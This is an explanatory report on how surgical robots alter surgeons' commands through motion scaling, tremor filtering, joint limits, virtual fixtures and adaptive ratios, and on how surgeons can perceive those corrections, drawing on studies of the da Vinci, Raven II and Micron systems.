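# How surgeons can see when a surgical robot has changed their commands

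## What lies between the surgeon's hand and the instrument

A surgical robot is a powered machine that holds and moves instruments in or on a patient's body, usually while a surgeon directs it. The best known is the da Vinci system, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. Surgeons used it for about 3.15 million procedures in 2025, according to a company filing cited in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026).

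In ordinary keyhole surgery, a rigid shaft links the surgeon's fingers to the tip of the instrument. A robot replaces the shaft with sensors, software and motors. The surgeon's movement is called the command, and the instrument's movement is called the executed motion. The two rarely match exactly, mostly for good reasons. For example, a robot that copied every tremor of the hand would be of little use inside an eye. But the surgeon often gets no signal when the two differ.

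### Two ways of joining a surgeon to a robot

In teleoperation, as with the da Vinci system, the surgeon sits at a console apart from the patient and moves a pair of hand controls. A robot at the operating table moves the instruments to match.

In cooperative control, the surgeon and the robot hold the same tool. Many bone-cutting robots work this way. The surgeon pushes the saw or burr, and the robot arm holding it yields or resists.

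Whether the robot is cooperative or teleoperated greatly affects what a surgeon can notice. When a cooperative robot stops the tool, it also stops the surgeon's hand, because the surgeon is holding the handle that the tool is mounted on. A teleoperated instrument can stand still while the surgeon's hands keep moving, and unless the hand controls push back, the surgeon can tell only by looking at the screen.

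### One movement, from hand to tip and back

*Human-centered transparency of grasping via a robot-assisted minimally invasive surgery system* (Milstein, Ganel and colleagues, 2017) describes a research teleoperator in enough detail to follow one movement through it. Suppose the operator moves the right hand 20 mm to the left while closing the finger and thumb.

Sensors in the hand control record seven numbers: the hand's position along three axes, its orientation as three angles, and the opening of the grip. A computer compares these numbers with a stored starting point and multiplies the difference by a set factor. It stores a new starting point whenever the operator uses the clutch, which briefly disconnects the controls so that the operator can return their hands to a comfortable position without moving the instruments. In this system, the factor was one half for position, so moving the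 hand 20 mm moved the instrument 10 mm, and zero for orientation, so twisting the wrist had no effect on the instrument.

The computer sends the result over a network to a second computer beside the robot, which calculates the joint angles that would put the instrument's tip in the desired place. A controller compares those angles with the measured ones and drives each motor in proportion to the difference. It also adds damping to resist fast movement and torque to support the arm's weight. Two cameras film the moving instrument at 60 frames a second, and a viewer shows one picture to each eye.

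The operator could tell what the instrument was doing only by watching it. The hand control had its own mechanical resistance but conveyed no force from the instrument. The same was normally true of hospital robots when Milstein and colleagues wrote. This has begun to change. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Intuitive announced European clearance in September 2026 for da Vinci 5 instruments that return pushing and pulling forces to the surgeon's hands.

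Control loops of this sort run 100 to 1,000 times a second, according to *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery* (Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues, 2021). The arm's motion still lags behind the command. Yee and colleagues, who used general-purpose robot arms for surgery, measured a delay of 85 milliseconds before the arm began to move. The arm then followed with a time constant of 205 milliseconds, meaning that after a sudden command it needed about another fifth of a second to cover 63% of the distance.

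### When a change counts as a correction

By the plainest measure, then, a robot alters every movement it receives. That measure is too broad to be useful, because surgeons get used to most of it. What matters is the gap between what the instrument does and what the surgeon's learned sense of the controls predicts:

correction = executed motion − expected motion

A surgeon who has worked for months at half scale moves a hand 20 mm and expects the instrument tip to move 10 mm. It does, so the correction is zero, even though the tip moved only half as far as the hand. If somebody then switches the setting to one quarter, the same hand movement moves the tip 5 mm instead of the expected 10 mm, and the correction is 5 mm backward. The correction is unannounced if nothing on the screen or in the hand controls signals the difference at the time. With practice at the new setting, the surgeon comes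 to expect 5 mm, and the correction shrinks to zero although the robot still scales the movement to one quarter.

Some evidence suggests that people adapt to a constant scaling this completely. Milstein and colleagues had 31 students pick up cylinders 4 to 12 mm wide through their robot. Each student used one of three fixed ratios between the opening of the fingers and the opening of the instrument's jaws throughout. The test relied on a difference between judging an object's size and reaching to grasp it. People's judgements vary more as the object gets bigger, but the variation in how far they open their fingers to grasp it stays the same. The students showed this difference through the robot at two of the three ratios, which suggests that they were grasping much as they would by hand. They did not show it at the finest ratio. The researchers propose that grasping stays natural as long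 as the ratio leaves enough room to open the jaws around the object.

The participants were students handling rigid cylinders, and no one's scaling ratio changed partway through. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people stop being surprised by a constant scaling, but it does not show how much a change in scaling would surprise them.

A robot can log the command and the executed motion, but no sensor records the motion the surgeon expected. Anyone who measures corrections under this definition therefore has to estimate the expected motion from what the surgeon has practised.

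Four kinds of change can produce a correction:

- Shrinking: the Symani, a commercial robot for microsurgery, offers motion scaling of up to 20 times, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025), so that 20 mm of hand movement can become 1 mm at the tip.
- Smoothing: robots for eye surgery steady the instrument against the natural tremor of the hand, an application that *Toward Autonomous Clinics* lists.
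- Blocking: a virtual fixture, meaning a boundary or path that exists only in software, halts a bone saw at the edge of the planned cut while the surgeon is still pushing.
- Steering: the TMINI, a handheld robotic tool for knee surgery, follows a plan made from a CT scan and automatically compensates for the surgeon's hand movement, as Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, note.

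Shrinking and smoothing usually act the same way wherever the instrument is, so a surgeon can learn them as one learns the weight of a tool. Blocking and steering depend on the instrument's position, so the same push can move the saw freely at one point and not at all a millimetre further on. Where that point lies depends on the plan and on registration, the alignment of the robot's coordinates with the patient's anatomy. The surgeon can see neither of these in the bone, so blocking and steering are much harder to predict.

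### Two meanings of "transparency"

Asking for surgical robots to be transparent is natural but ambiguous, because "transparent" has two established meanings in robotics, and they can conflict. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (Alonso and de la Puente, 2018) calls transparency a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's term for a word with several meanings packed inside.

Control engineers call a teleoperator transparent if it reproduces the hand's movement exactly and returns the forces at the instrument so well that the operator does not feel the machine. In this report, "fidelity" means that property. "Transparency" means that the operator can tell what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next, as it does in research on how people work with robots.

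The classical definition of fidelity requires both ends of the system to move and respond identically. Milstein and colleagues point out that scaling and tremor filtering do not meet this requirement. Some of the main attractions of a surgical robot therefore count as losses of fidelity.

A surgical robot can be transparent even when it doesn't copy the surgeon's movements faithfully. For example, a robot that divides every movement by ten and shows the factor on the screen has poor fidelity, but its operator knows precisely what it is doing. If a robot instead copies the hand perfectly at full size but displays nothing about its own state, the surgeon can't see that a joint is close to the end of its travel before the arm suddenly stops.

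Engineers have put far more work into fidelity than into making a robot's behaviour observable or predictable. A 2018 survey by Alonso and de la Puente found many mature algorithms for improving fidelity, while those for observability or predictability were few and recent.

### Perceiving, understanding, projecting

Human-factors researchers usually describe what a surgeon would need to know to follow a correction with Mica Endsley's model of situation awareness, an operator's grasp of what is going on. The model has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next.

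When a bone saw meets a software boundary, the surgeon perceives that the blade has stopped while the hand is still pushing. The surgeon comprehends the stop by recognising that the boundary caused it, rather than dense bone or a failed motor. A surgeon who perceives the stop but misunderstands it may well push harder. To project is to expect the blade to run freely again as soon as the hand pulls back, and to stop again at the next edge of the plan.

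Later researchers turned the same three levels into requirements for interfaces. A display should support perception of the robot's current state and plan, comprehension of the reasoning and limits behind its behaviour, and projection of what it is likely to do, including how likely it is to fail. Alonso and de la Puente report that a great many lapses in situation awareness begin at the lowest level, perception, because the system never clearly provided the information. An unannounced correction creates this problem, because the surgeon can perceive it only by noticing that the instrument on the screen is not quite where they meant it to be.

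All three levels become harder as a robot does more by itself. Alonso and de la Puente associate high autonomy with low situation awareness and a greater risk that the operator trusts the system too much.

### How much surgical robots do by themselves in late 2026

Researchers grade the autonomy of surgical robots on a six-level scale that a group led by Guang-Zhong Yang adapted from the scales for self-driving cars and published in 2017. Lee and colleagues used a version that starts at Level 1 to classify the 49 surgical robots they found among US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearances from 2015 to 2023.

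| Level | What the robot does | FDA-cleared robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the surgeon's movements | outside the version used |
| 1, robot assistance | Assists under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for one task | 4 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Generates a plan for the individual patient and carries it out with the surgeon's approval | 3 |
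| 4, high autonomy | Plans and performs a series of tasks under supervision | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs a whole operation with no human input | 0 |

The grades vary more between papers than they appear to in the table. Lee and colleagues put robots that mill bone by themselves at Level 3. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put the same kind of machine at Level 4 because the robot, rather than the surgeon's hand, removes the tissue. Lee and colleagues put the da Vinci at Level 1, while Battaglia and colleagues put it at the very bottom of the range, describing it as a system designed without any intelligence.

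The scale has a more serious weakness for the study of corrections, which is that a low grade doesn't guarantee that the instrument moves as the surgeon's hand does. The grade depends on who plans and performs the task, so a robot can stay at Level 1, under the surgeon's continuous control, while it shrinks, smooths and blocks the surgeon's movements.

Nearly all clinical use also remains at Level 1, according to *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, an August 2026 review that found no Level 4 or 5 device in clinical use. On a da Vinci, the surgeon controls both the camera and the instruments. Hospital robots scale the surgeon's movements and reduce tremor, and some models return forces to the hand. The Senhance, a robot for abdominal surgery, can also move its camera automatically or by following the surgeon's eyes.

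A smaller group of machines cuts patients without a surgeon's hand on the tool. The TSolution One mills bone for knee and hip implants while the surgeon watches. The AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a waterjet, following a map the surgeon has defined. Lasers reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. These machines all carry out a plan that a surgeon set beforehand, mostly on tissue that holds its shape or that the team can hold still.

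The bowel and gallbladder shift and stretch as the surgeon works on them, and autonomous robots for operating on such tissue are still experimental. The result that drew the most attention came from Johns Hopkins University in 2025, when a system called SRT-H, trained on videos of surgeons, performed a sequence of 17 gallbladder-removal tasks on eight gallbladders. Nordqvist stresses that all eight were outside a living body.

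Such robots have also operated on live animals. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that an earlier robot, STAR, stitched bowel in four pigs more consistently than expert surgeons did in the same setting. In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026), a learned program reached for, grasped and pulled back the bowel of live pigs with one instrument while a human controlled the other.

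Yee and colleagues went further in September 2026 with a program trained on 849 recordings of a surgeon removing the appendix from live rabbits with hand-held instruments. They let it control two robot arms in four other rabbits, with an electric cutting current switched on. It completed the removal in three of the four, in runs of 15 to 34 seconds, without the surgeon touching the instruments.

The surgeon still took part in each run. Software meant to recognise the stage of the operation identified the same stage as the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, so the surgeon pressed a key to move the program to the next stage, and could take back control at any moment. In the fourth rabbit, a software limit on the joints stopped the left arm before any command from the program had been carried out on tissue, and the team finished the operation by hand.

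## Scaling, smoothing and limits that are always on

A teleoperated robot scales down and smooths the surgeon's hand movements throughout an operation, so scaling and smoothing produce a correction only when a setting changes. The arm also stops following the hand when it reaches the end of its range of motion, and such a limit can produce a correction at any time.

### The basic mapping

In its simplest form, the rule that turns a hand movement into an instrument movement is

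tip displacement = s × R × F(hand displacement)

where F is a filter that smooths the movement, R is a rotation and s is the scale factor. Surgeons usually meet the scale factor as a ratio. At 3:1, s is one third, so a 15 mm hand movement gives 5 mm at the tip.

The computer rotates each hand movement to match the camera's view, so that when the surgeon pushes left, the tip goes left on the screen wherever the camera points. To do this, it needs the correct camera angle. If the angle were wrong by 30 degrees, the 5 mm movement could end about 2.6 mm from where the surgeon expected it. On the da Vinci Si, an older model, staff can select the angle by hand. Intuitive Surgical's *da Vinci Si* (2014), a draft user manual from a filing with the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that instrument motion "may appear non-intuitive" if staff select the wrong angle.

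The scale factor applies only to position. Richter, Orosco and Yip explain in *Motion Scaling Solutions for Improved Performance in High Delay Surgical Teleoperation* (2019) that the da Vinci reproduces wrist rotation one to one, so that the instrument never points in an obviously different direction from the hand. At 3:1 scaling, if a surgeon moves a hand 15 mm while twisting it 30 degrees, the instrument moves 5 mm and turns the full 30 degrees.

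At each small step, the computer scales the latest change in hand position and adds it to the tip's previous target. Because it works with changes rather than absolute positions, the instrument does not jump when the ratio switches. The surgeon notices the new ratio only when the next movement is longer or shorter than expected.

### Smoothing out tremor

Intuitive lists tremor filtration among the features of its da Vinci systems. The simplest filter that could do the job is a first-order low-pass filter, which lets slow movement through and weakens fast movement. A single number, the cutoff frequency fc, sets its behaviour:

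share of a movement at frequency f that gets through = 1 / √(1 + (f/fc)²)

delay added to slow movement ≈ 1 / (2π × fc)

In an illustrative example that does not describe any commercial robot, the filter has a cutoff of 6 Hz (six cycles a second) and the surgeon's hand trembles at 10 Hz. The filter lets 51% of the tremor through, so a shake of 0.3 mm becomes about 0.15 mm, and 3:1 scaling reduces it to 0.05 mm at the tip. The tip follows slow movements about 27 milliseconds late. If the hand travels at 50 mm a second, the tip trails its proper position by about 0.4 mm and covers that distance after the hand has stopped.

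A stronger filter adds more delay. With a cutoff of 2 Hz, only 20% of the tremor gets through, but slow movements arrive 80 milliseconds late. The filter also weakens quick deliberate movements along with tremor. Even at the gentler 6 Hz setting, a surgeon who moves a hand back and forth three times a second loses about a tenth of the stroke.

Smoothing can reduce the robot arm's own shaking as well as the surgeon's tremor. *Robotic surgical system with joint motion controller* (Prisco and Rosa, 2011), a patent held by Intuitive, describes a filter that weakens some of the hand's input to reduce vibration at the instrument tip. The patent does not show which robots use this filter.

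Scaling also reduces tremor, because it shrinks every hand movement, and it reduces slow errors of aim that a tremor filter lets through. An early experiment suggests that reducing these slow errors matters more. Prasad, Prasad and colleagues (2004), in *Surgical robotics*, asked 15 people with no surgical experience to push a fine needle into the centre of archery targets with rings 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 mm across. They used ordinary keyhole instruments and a robot at three scaling settings.

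The robot was significantly more accurate than the ordinary instruments when it scaled motion at 2.5:1 or 7:1 (p < 0.001 for each), but not at 1:1, with tremor filtering alone. The researchers concluded that scaling accounts for most of a robot's gain in accuracy.

The result is good evidence for scaling and weaker evidence against filtering. The 1:1 test compared a robot with a filter to no robot at all, so any awkwardness in using the robot could have hidden a benefit of the filter. The participants were also novices, using a robot from more than twenty years ago. The researchers also report that scaling made people equally accurate with both hands, but this is hard to interpret because they found no significant difference between the hands with ordinary instruments either.

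### Clutching

With 3:1 scaling, moving the tip 60 mm takes 180 mm of hand travel, which can carry the hand controls to the end of their range. The surgeon then uses the clutch to move the controls back while the instrument stays still.

The da Vinci Si has two kinds of clutch. A sliding switch on each hand control disconnects that hand only, and a foot pedal disconnects both. To resume, the surgeon must release the clutch and "match grips", first by opening, closing or turning the grip slightly to show that they intend to take control, and then by bringing it to the same angle as the instrument's jaws. Intuitive Surgical says this step prevents accidental activation and keeps an instrument from dropping whatever it is holding.

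Clutching changes how the hands line up with the instruments. Suppose the surgeon clutches the right control, raises it 100 mm and reconnects. The two tips are still level on the screen, but the right hand is now 100 mm higher. The next 15 mm of hand movement still moves the tip 5 mm, so this is not a correction under this report's definition. But the surgeon can no longer judge the distance between the tips from the distance between their hands, and has to rely on the picture.

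### When the arm cannot follow

The mapping produces a target for the tip that the arm sometimes cannot reach. A joint may be at the end of its travel, the surgeon's hand may be moving faster than the software's speed limit allows, or the arm may be pressing against something. When Yee and colleagues operated on their fourth rabbit, a joint limit stopped the robot's left arm.

When the robot reaches a joint limit, the surgeon sees the instrument stop while their hand keeps moving. A collision looks the same. Intuitive Surgical tells users of the Si that if the hand controls move but the instrument does not, two instruments or arms may have collided, or an arm may be touching the patient.

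Some of these events have their own signals. Intuitive Surgical lists messages for the Si that include "Instrument arm not free to move" and "Excessive force detected. Examine arm." With certain instruments, if an outside force acts on the arm for more than 300 milliseconds, the arm stops following the surgeon and the system beeps until the force ends.

What happens after a stop depends on what the software does with the movement it could not carry out. Suppose the tip has reached a limit at 3:1 and the surgeon pushes 15 mm further. There are two simple designs:

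- The software keeps moving the target, which ends up 5 mm out of reach. The surgeon then has to pull back 15 mm before the tip moves at all.
- The software holds the target at the limit. The tip responds as soon as the hand turns back, but the hand and the tip are now out of step by the amount of the extra push, as if the surgeon had clutched.

A speed limit is harder to notice, because the instrument keeps moving, only slightly differently from what the surgeon expected. Suppose the software caps the tip at 100 mm a second, again an illustrative figure, and the surgeon moves a hand at 450 mm a second for a fifth of a second. With 3:1 scaling the tip should travel 30 mm, but it has covered only 20 mm when the hand stops. If the software keeps the original target, the tip then moves another 10 mm while the hand is still. If it discards the excess, the tip stays 10 mm short.

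### What the da Vinci Si shows the surgeon

The Si offers three scaling ratios: Quick (1.5:1), Normal (2:1) and Fine (3:1, the default). A 15 mm hand movement moves the tip 10, 7.5 or 5 mm, respectively.

The current scaling ratio appears on the touchpad, a small screen on the console, but the surgeon works with their head in a separate 3D viewer. If they lift their head out of the viewer, infrared sensors detect this and the instruments stop following their hands. Checking the ratio on the touchpad therefore interrupts the operation, unless somebody else reads it out. The touchpad also locks when the surgeon takes control of the instruments, to prevent accidental changes.

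| Setting or event | Where the da Vinci Si shows it |
|---|---|
| Scaling ratio | Touchpad, but not among the indicators listed for the viewer |
| Clutch in use | Icon in the viewer |
| Camera angle, camera rotation and digital zoom | Top of the viewer |
| Excessive force on an arm | Icon in the viewer, in that arm's message area |
| Strength of tremor filtering | No entry in the manual's tables of adjustable settings |

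The viewer always displays the digital zoom level, although zoom changes only how far the tip seems to travel, by enlarging the picture. Scaling changes how far the tip actually travels, but its setting is on the other screen.

This hardly matters to a surgeon who always works at one ratio. The Si saves the ratio in each surgeon's profile and restores it when they log in. When two surgeons operate together from two consoles, each console keeps its own ratio, and an instrument passed from one surgeon to the other switches to the receiving surgeon's ratio.

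The arrangement can fail when a surgeon works under the wrong profile. A surgeon used to Quick who sits down at a console set to Fine gets half the tip movement they expect, and none of the indicators listed for the viewer would show this. The surgeon would probably notice within a few movements because the error is large. A change from Quick to Normal would be harder to notice, since the tip would move 7.5 mm when the surgeon expected 10 mm.

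The manual covers one older model, and newer consoles may display more.

### Scaling when the picture arrives late

When the surgeon and the patient are far apart, the network delays both the command and the returning picture. *Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery* (Lim, Richter and colleagues, 2025) collects earlier findings on how much delay surgeons can tolerate. The first transatlantic operation, in 2001, had a round-trip delay of 155 milliseconds. In one account, surgeons adapted to delays of up to 150 milliseconds with little conscious effort but had to slow down deliberately beyond about 175 to 200 milliseconds. Another team put the practical limit at 320 milliseconds, while some studies found that performance suffered at delays as short as 50 milliseconds.

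Delay causes overshoot because the surgeon stops when the tip appears to reach the target, and by then the real tip has passed it. The overshoot is roughly the tip's speed multiplied by the delay. With a half-second delay and a hand moving at 30 mm a second, the tip overshoots by 15 mm at full scale but only 3 mm at a scale factor of 0.2.

Lim and colleagues tested how far to reduce the scale. Ten people with no experience of telesurgery used a computer mouse to steer an on-screen instrument from target to target. They worked through every combination of six scale factors, from 0.1 to 1, and four delays, from zero to 0.75 seconds. The researchers measured speed in a way that allowed for the difficulty of each target, and measured error as overshoot plus distance from the target's centre. They then combined the two:

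performance = (1 − w) × speed − w × error

The weight w sets the relative importance of accuracy and speed. When the two were weighted equally, scale factors below 0.5 gave significantly better performance than full scale at every delay except zero. The smallest factors slowed people down, though not significantly at the longest delay, where moving quickly mostly led to overshooting.

The best scale factor generally fell as the delay grew, but it differed from person to person at the same delay, and it fell further when the researchers gave accuracy more weight. Choosing a factor therefore partly means deciding how much speed to give up. For each participant, the researchers fitted a curved surface that predicted performance from delay and scale factor, and used it to pick the best factor for any delay. They could make good predictions from fewer trials when they started with the other nine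 people's data.

They repeated the test on a da Vinci Research Kit, a laboratory version of the hospital robot. Participants moved objects between pegs at delays of 0.2 and 0.5 seconds and scale factors from 0.1 to 0.4, while a sensor under the board measured force. Larger scale factors made participants faster and increased the force (p < 0.001 for both). The longer delay slowed participants down but did not significantly change the force (p = 0.41).

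This second test provides weaker evidence than the first. Lim and colleagues do not say how many people took part, but their statistics imply 79 trials, or about ten people doing eight each. The team appears to have treated the trials as independent, although each person did several. They delayed the arm but not the camera, which reproduces the lag between moving a hand and seeing the tip respond, but a surgeon operating over a real network would also see the tissue late.

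### Ratios that change during the task

A small fixed scale factor is safe but slow. Adaptive scaling is meant to avoid the slowness by changing the factor as the surgeon works. Richter and colleagues studied scaling because they thought semi-automation and self-correcting robots would place too great a technical and ethical burden on commercial systems. They compared three fixed factors with two adaptive methods. One reduced the factor as the instrument tip approached an obstacle, and the other increased it when the hand moved faster, on the theory that people slow down when they need precision.

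Seventeen participants used a da Vinci robot to pass rubber rings between pegs, both with no delay and with a 750-millisecond round-trip delay. Participants got one error point for touching a peg, three for dropping a ring and up to twenty for knocking a peg over. The table gives the averages.

| Scale factor | Error, no delay | Error, 750 ms | Seconds, no delay | Seconds, 750 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
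| Fixed at 0.3 | 6.0 | 16.4 | 40.3 | 106 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 4.5 | 13.2 | 44.3 | 92.5 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 5.4 | 9.3 | 72.7 | 131 |
| Set by position, 0.1 to 0.2 | 6.1 | 12.3 | 60.0 | 116 |
| Set by hand speed, 0.1 upward | 4.8 | 9.3 | 53.2 | 113 |

Under delay, speed-based scaling kept errors as low as the smallest fixed factor did, in less time. Compared with a fixed factor of 0.2, it cut errors by 29% but took 22% longer. Without delay, no method significantly reduced errors. Scaling did help without delay in the needle experiment, but Prasad and colleagues compared scaled movement with full-size movement, whereas even the largest factor here shrank movement to less than a third.

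Position-based scaling did worse because it depended on a map of obstacles. The researchers knew exactly where the pegs were but had not included the robot's other arm as an obstacle, so the scaling gave little help when one arm passed a ring to the other. Participants dropped seven rings during these hand-offs, compared with two when the scaling factor was fixed at 0.1. In a patient, the software would need to map tissue that moves.

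An adaptive ratio is likely to be harder to learn than a fixed one. With a fixed ratio, the surgeon can predict how far the tip will move from how far the hand moves. With speed-based scaling, the surgeon also has to allow for the hand's speed. Suppose, for illustration, that the scaling factor is 0.1 plus 0.002 for every mm/s of hand speed. If the surgeon moves a hand 60 mm out at 100 mm/s, the tip travels 18 mm. If the surgeon then brings the hand back at 10 mm/s, the tip returns only 7.2 mm, so it ends up 10.8 mm from where it started even though the hand is back at its starting point.

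Richter and colleagues gave participants only 20 seconds to get used to each method and designed the test so that good results would indicate intuitive control. They also point out that computer mice adjust to speed in the same way by default, and that most people use them without trouble. But participants could see the tip throughout and correct its course, so their low error scores show that they could steer by eye, but not whether they could predict where a movement would end.

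A ratio that changes with the network delay would be even harder to anticipate than one that changes with hand speed, because surgeons at least know how fast their hands are moving. Lim and colleagues suggest adjusting the ratio in real time as the delay changes, although their participants did each trial at one fixed delay and one fixed ratio. Suppose the connection slows and the software cuts the ratio from 0.4 to 0.2. A 15 mm hand movement that moved the instrument tip 6 mm now moves it 3 mm. Unless the console displays the change, the surgeon's first sign of it is that the tip moves less than expected.

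## Boundaries and guides that block or redirect the instrument

Unlike scaling and smoothing, a virtual fixture acts only in particular places, so practice with the controls does not teach a surgeon where to expect it. *Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robot-Assisted Manipulation* (Abbott, Marayong and Okamura, 2007) compares a virtual fixture to a ruler, which helps people draw a line faster and straighter than freehand. The paper describes two kinds, forbidden-region fixtures, which keep the instrument out of an area such as the space around an artery, and guidance fixtures, which help it follow a path or surface such as the planned line of a cut.

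### How a boundary stops the tip

The surgeon again moves a hand 15 mm at 3:1 scaling and expects the tip to move 5 mm, but this time a forbidden region begins 4 mm ahead of the tip.

Software can enforce the boundary with an imaginary point called a proxy, a method that Nia Kosari (2013), in *Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robotic Surgery*, uses. In open space, the proxy goes wherever the surgeon's command goes. Many times a second, the software repeats these steps:

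1. It calculates where the hand movement would put the tip.
2. It checks whether that point lies inside the forbidden region.
3. If it does, the software leaves the proxy on the surface of the region, as near as it can get to the commanded point.
4. It sends the robot to the proxy, pushes back on the surgeon's hand, or does both.

If the robot follows the proxy, the tip stops after 4 mm. The surgeon expected 5 mm, so the correction is 1 mm backward. The hand is now 3 mm past the point where the tip stopped and must move back 3 mm before the tip leaves the boundary.

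The push on the hand usually follows the law of a spring:

force = stiffness × penetration depth

The penetration depth is how far the commanded point has gone past the boundary, which is 1 mm here. With an illustrative stiffness of 2 newtons per millimetre, the surgeon feels a force of 2 newtons, roughly the weight of a 200-gram object. The force is zero outside the region.

Because a spring pushes back only when compressed, the surgeon feels nothing until the command has crossed the boundary. A stiffer spring gives a clearer signal for a smaller intrusion, but Abbott and colleagues point out that too much stiffness makes the system unstable.

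### The same force with the tip in different places

Nia Kosari built three versions of such a boundary on the Raven II, a surgical research robot, using hand controls that can push back. They differ in what the robot follows and in which position sets the force. The table applies them to the 5 mm movement, assuming the surgeon pushes through the resistance and moves their hand the full 15 mm.

| Robot follows | Force depends on | Where the tip ends up | Force on the hand |
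|---|---|---|---|
| The hand | Position of the hand | 1 mm inside the forbidden region | 2 N, starting when the command crosses the boundary |
| The hand | Position of the robot | 1 mm inside the forbidden region | 2 N, starting when the tip crosses the boundary |
| The proxy | Position of the hand | At the boundary | 2 N, starting when the command crosses the boundary |

The surgeon feels 2 newtons in every case, but the boundary holds in only one. To interpret the force, a surgeon has to know which design the robot uses.

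The force can also be wrong if it depends on the position of the surgeon's hand and something knocks the robot's arm off course. The surgeon may then feel resistance while the instrument is safely outside the region, or no resistance while it is inside. Basing the force on the robot's position avoids this error, but the surgeon feels the force later because the arm has to move first.

Nia Kosari compared the designs by sending the robot toward a sloping surface along a computer-generated path. The robot went through the surface when it followed the commanded position and stopped at the surface when it followed the proxy. No one held the controls, so the comparison shows where the instrument goes but not how an operator would interpret the force.

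Abbott and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a teleoperated system. A boundary that acts on the hand controls was best at resisting the operator's own commands, while one that acts on the robot was best at resisting outside disturbances to the robot.

### How a guide bends a movement

A guidance fixture splits each movement into a part along the preferred path and a part across it. It passes the first part unchanged and shrinks the second:

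tip movement = movement along the path + c × movement across the path

The factor c ranges from 0, where the tip can move only along the guide, to 1, where there is no guidance.

Suppose the surgeon's 5 mm movement points 30 degrees away from the path, so that it has a 4.3 mm component along the path and a 2.5 mm component across it. If c is 0.2, the tip still moves 4.3 mm along the path but only 0.5 mm across it, and lands 2 mm to the side of where the surgeon expected. This correction is twice as large as the one at the boundary, but it is probably easier to miss because the tip never stops and travels 4.4 mm in total, close to the surgeon's 5 mm.

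On a cooperative robot, the same rule can act on the surgeon's push. Abbott and colleagues used the Steady-Hand Robot, built at Johns Hopkins University for microsurgery. It moves at a speed proportional to the force on its handle, so it stays still when nobody pushes. Their software splits the force into the two parts and discards some or all of the force across the path. To create a forbidden region, the software sets c to zero for any push into that region.

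In one study, people worked with different strengths of guidance along a wavy line. When they followed the line, guidance made them significantly more accurate but not significantly faster. In two other tasks, they had to fight the guide to leave the line, either to reach a target beside it or to steer around an area. The stronger the guide was, the longer they took, and their errors also rose slightly.

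Abbott and colleagues treat these two tasks as a stand-in for working with a misplaced guide. The tasks do show how overriding a guide hinders the user. But the participants knew from their instructions that they had to leave the line, whereas a surgeon would first have to discover that the guide was misplaced.

### What reaches the hand in each kind of device

The same boundary produces different sensations depending on what connects the hand to the tip.

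In teleoperation, the surgeon feels the boundary only if motors in the hand controls push back. Otherwise, the stop looks just like a joint limit or a collision.

When a cooperative robot stops the tool, it also stops the surgeon's hand. Software can make the boundary of a robot like the Steady-Hand completely rigid by never commanding a movement into the forbidden region. The surgeon will almost certainly notice a dead stop, but the stop alone does not show what caused it. Soft guidance is harder to notice, because the tool keeps moving and only moves less to one side than the surgeon's push would suggest.

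An active handheld tool has motors between its handle and its tip. No robot arm restrains the handle, and the motors move the tip to cancel part of the surgeon's hand movement. At a boundary, the motors can therefore hold the tip still while the hand keeps moving and feels no resistance. Of the three arrangements, this one gives the surgeon the least information by touch about a correction.

### Micron, a handheld tool that corrects its own tip

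The best-studied example is Micron, a tool for eye surgery and other microsurgery developed at Carnegie Mellon University and Johns Hopkins from about 2010. Optical trackers follow the handle and tip, and the control software updates 1,000 times a second. The motors can move the tip within a cylinder of about 4 by 4 mm.

Micron began as a tremor-cancelling tool. *Advancements in robotic surgery for vitreoretinal diseases*, a review of robots for operating at the back of the eye, reports that Micron reduced positioning error by 32 to 52% in tests with surgeons and non-surgeons. But a tremor filter separates error from intended movement only by speed, so if the hand drifts slowly off a blood vessel, the filter does not correct it.

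A virtual fixture can remove slow errors too, because the software has a target line to compare the tip with. In *Vision-Based Control of a Handheld Surgical Micromanipulator with Virtual Fixtures*, Becker, MacLachlan and colleagues (2013) generated such lines from live microscope video. Fixtures significantly outperformed tremor cancellation in artificial tracing tasks (p < 0.05). They also significantly reduced positioning error and the force on the tissue during vein tracing and membrane peeling in model eyes. The advantage depends on the software having the right line, because a fixture on the wrong vessel would steady the tip just as well over the wrong place.

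Making corrections invisible also caused a problem for the researchers. When a fixture holds the tip on its line, the operator can no longer see the hand drifting, and the drift continues until the motors run out of travel. Rodríguez Palma, Becker and colleagues addressed this in *Comparative Evaluation of Monocular Augmented-Reality Display for Surgical Microscopes* (2012) by displaying a green circle at the goal and a blue one at the "null position", where the tip would be if the motors were off. The blue circle grew or shrank to show depth errors. Operators had to keep the two circles roughly together.

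The null position is unusually useful for studying corrections because it can stand in for the movement the operator expected. If the operator expects Micron to behave like an ordinary instrument, they expect the tip to be at the null position, and the correction is the distance from there to the real tip. In this experiment, the software reduced every departure from the target line to a third. If the hand strayed 300 micrometres, the tip strayed 100, so the correction was 200. The circles showed the operator the full 300 micrometres that the hand had strayed.

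Three novices and one experienced eye surgeon had to trace a circle half a millimetre wide while holding the tip half a millimetre above a rubber surface. They saw the circles on a flat monitor, on a 3D monitor or through one eyepiece of the microscope. The novices made eight attempts with each display, and the surgeon made twelve. Both the novices and the surgeon made significantly smaller errors with the eyepiece (p < 0.05), and the 3D monitor gave the surgeon no advantage over the flat one.

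The experiment does not isolate the effect of the circles, since every display included them. People using the eyepiece also saw the work directly through the microscope, with a sharper picture and less delay than a monitor could give. The researchers think this explains the result.

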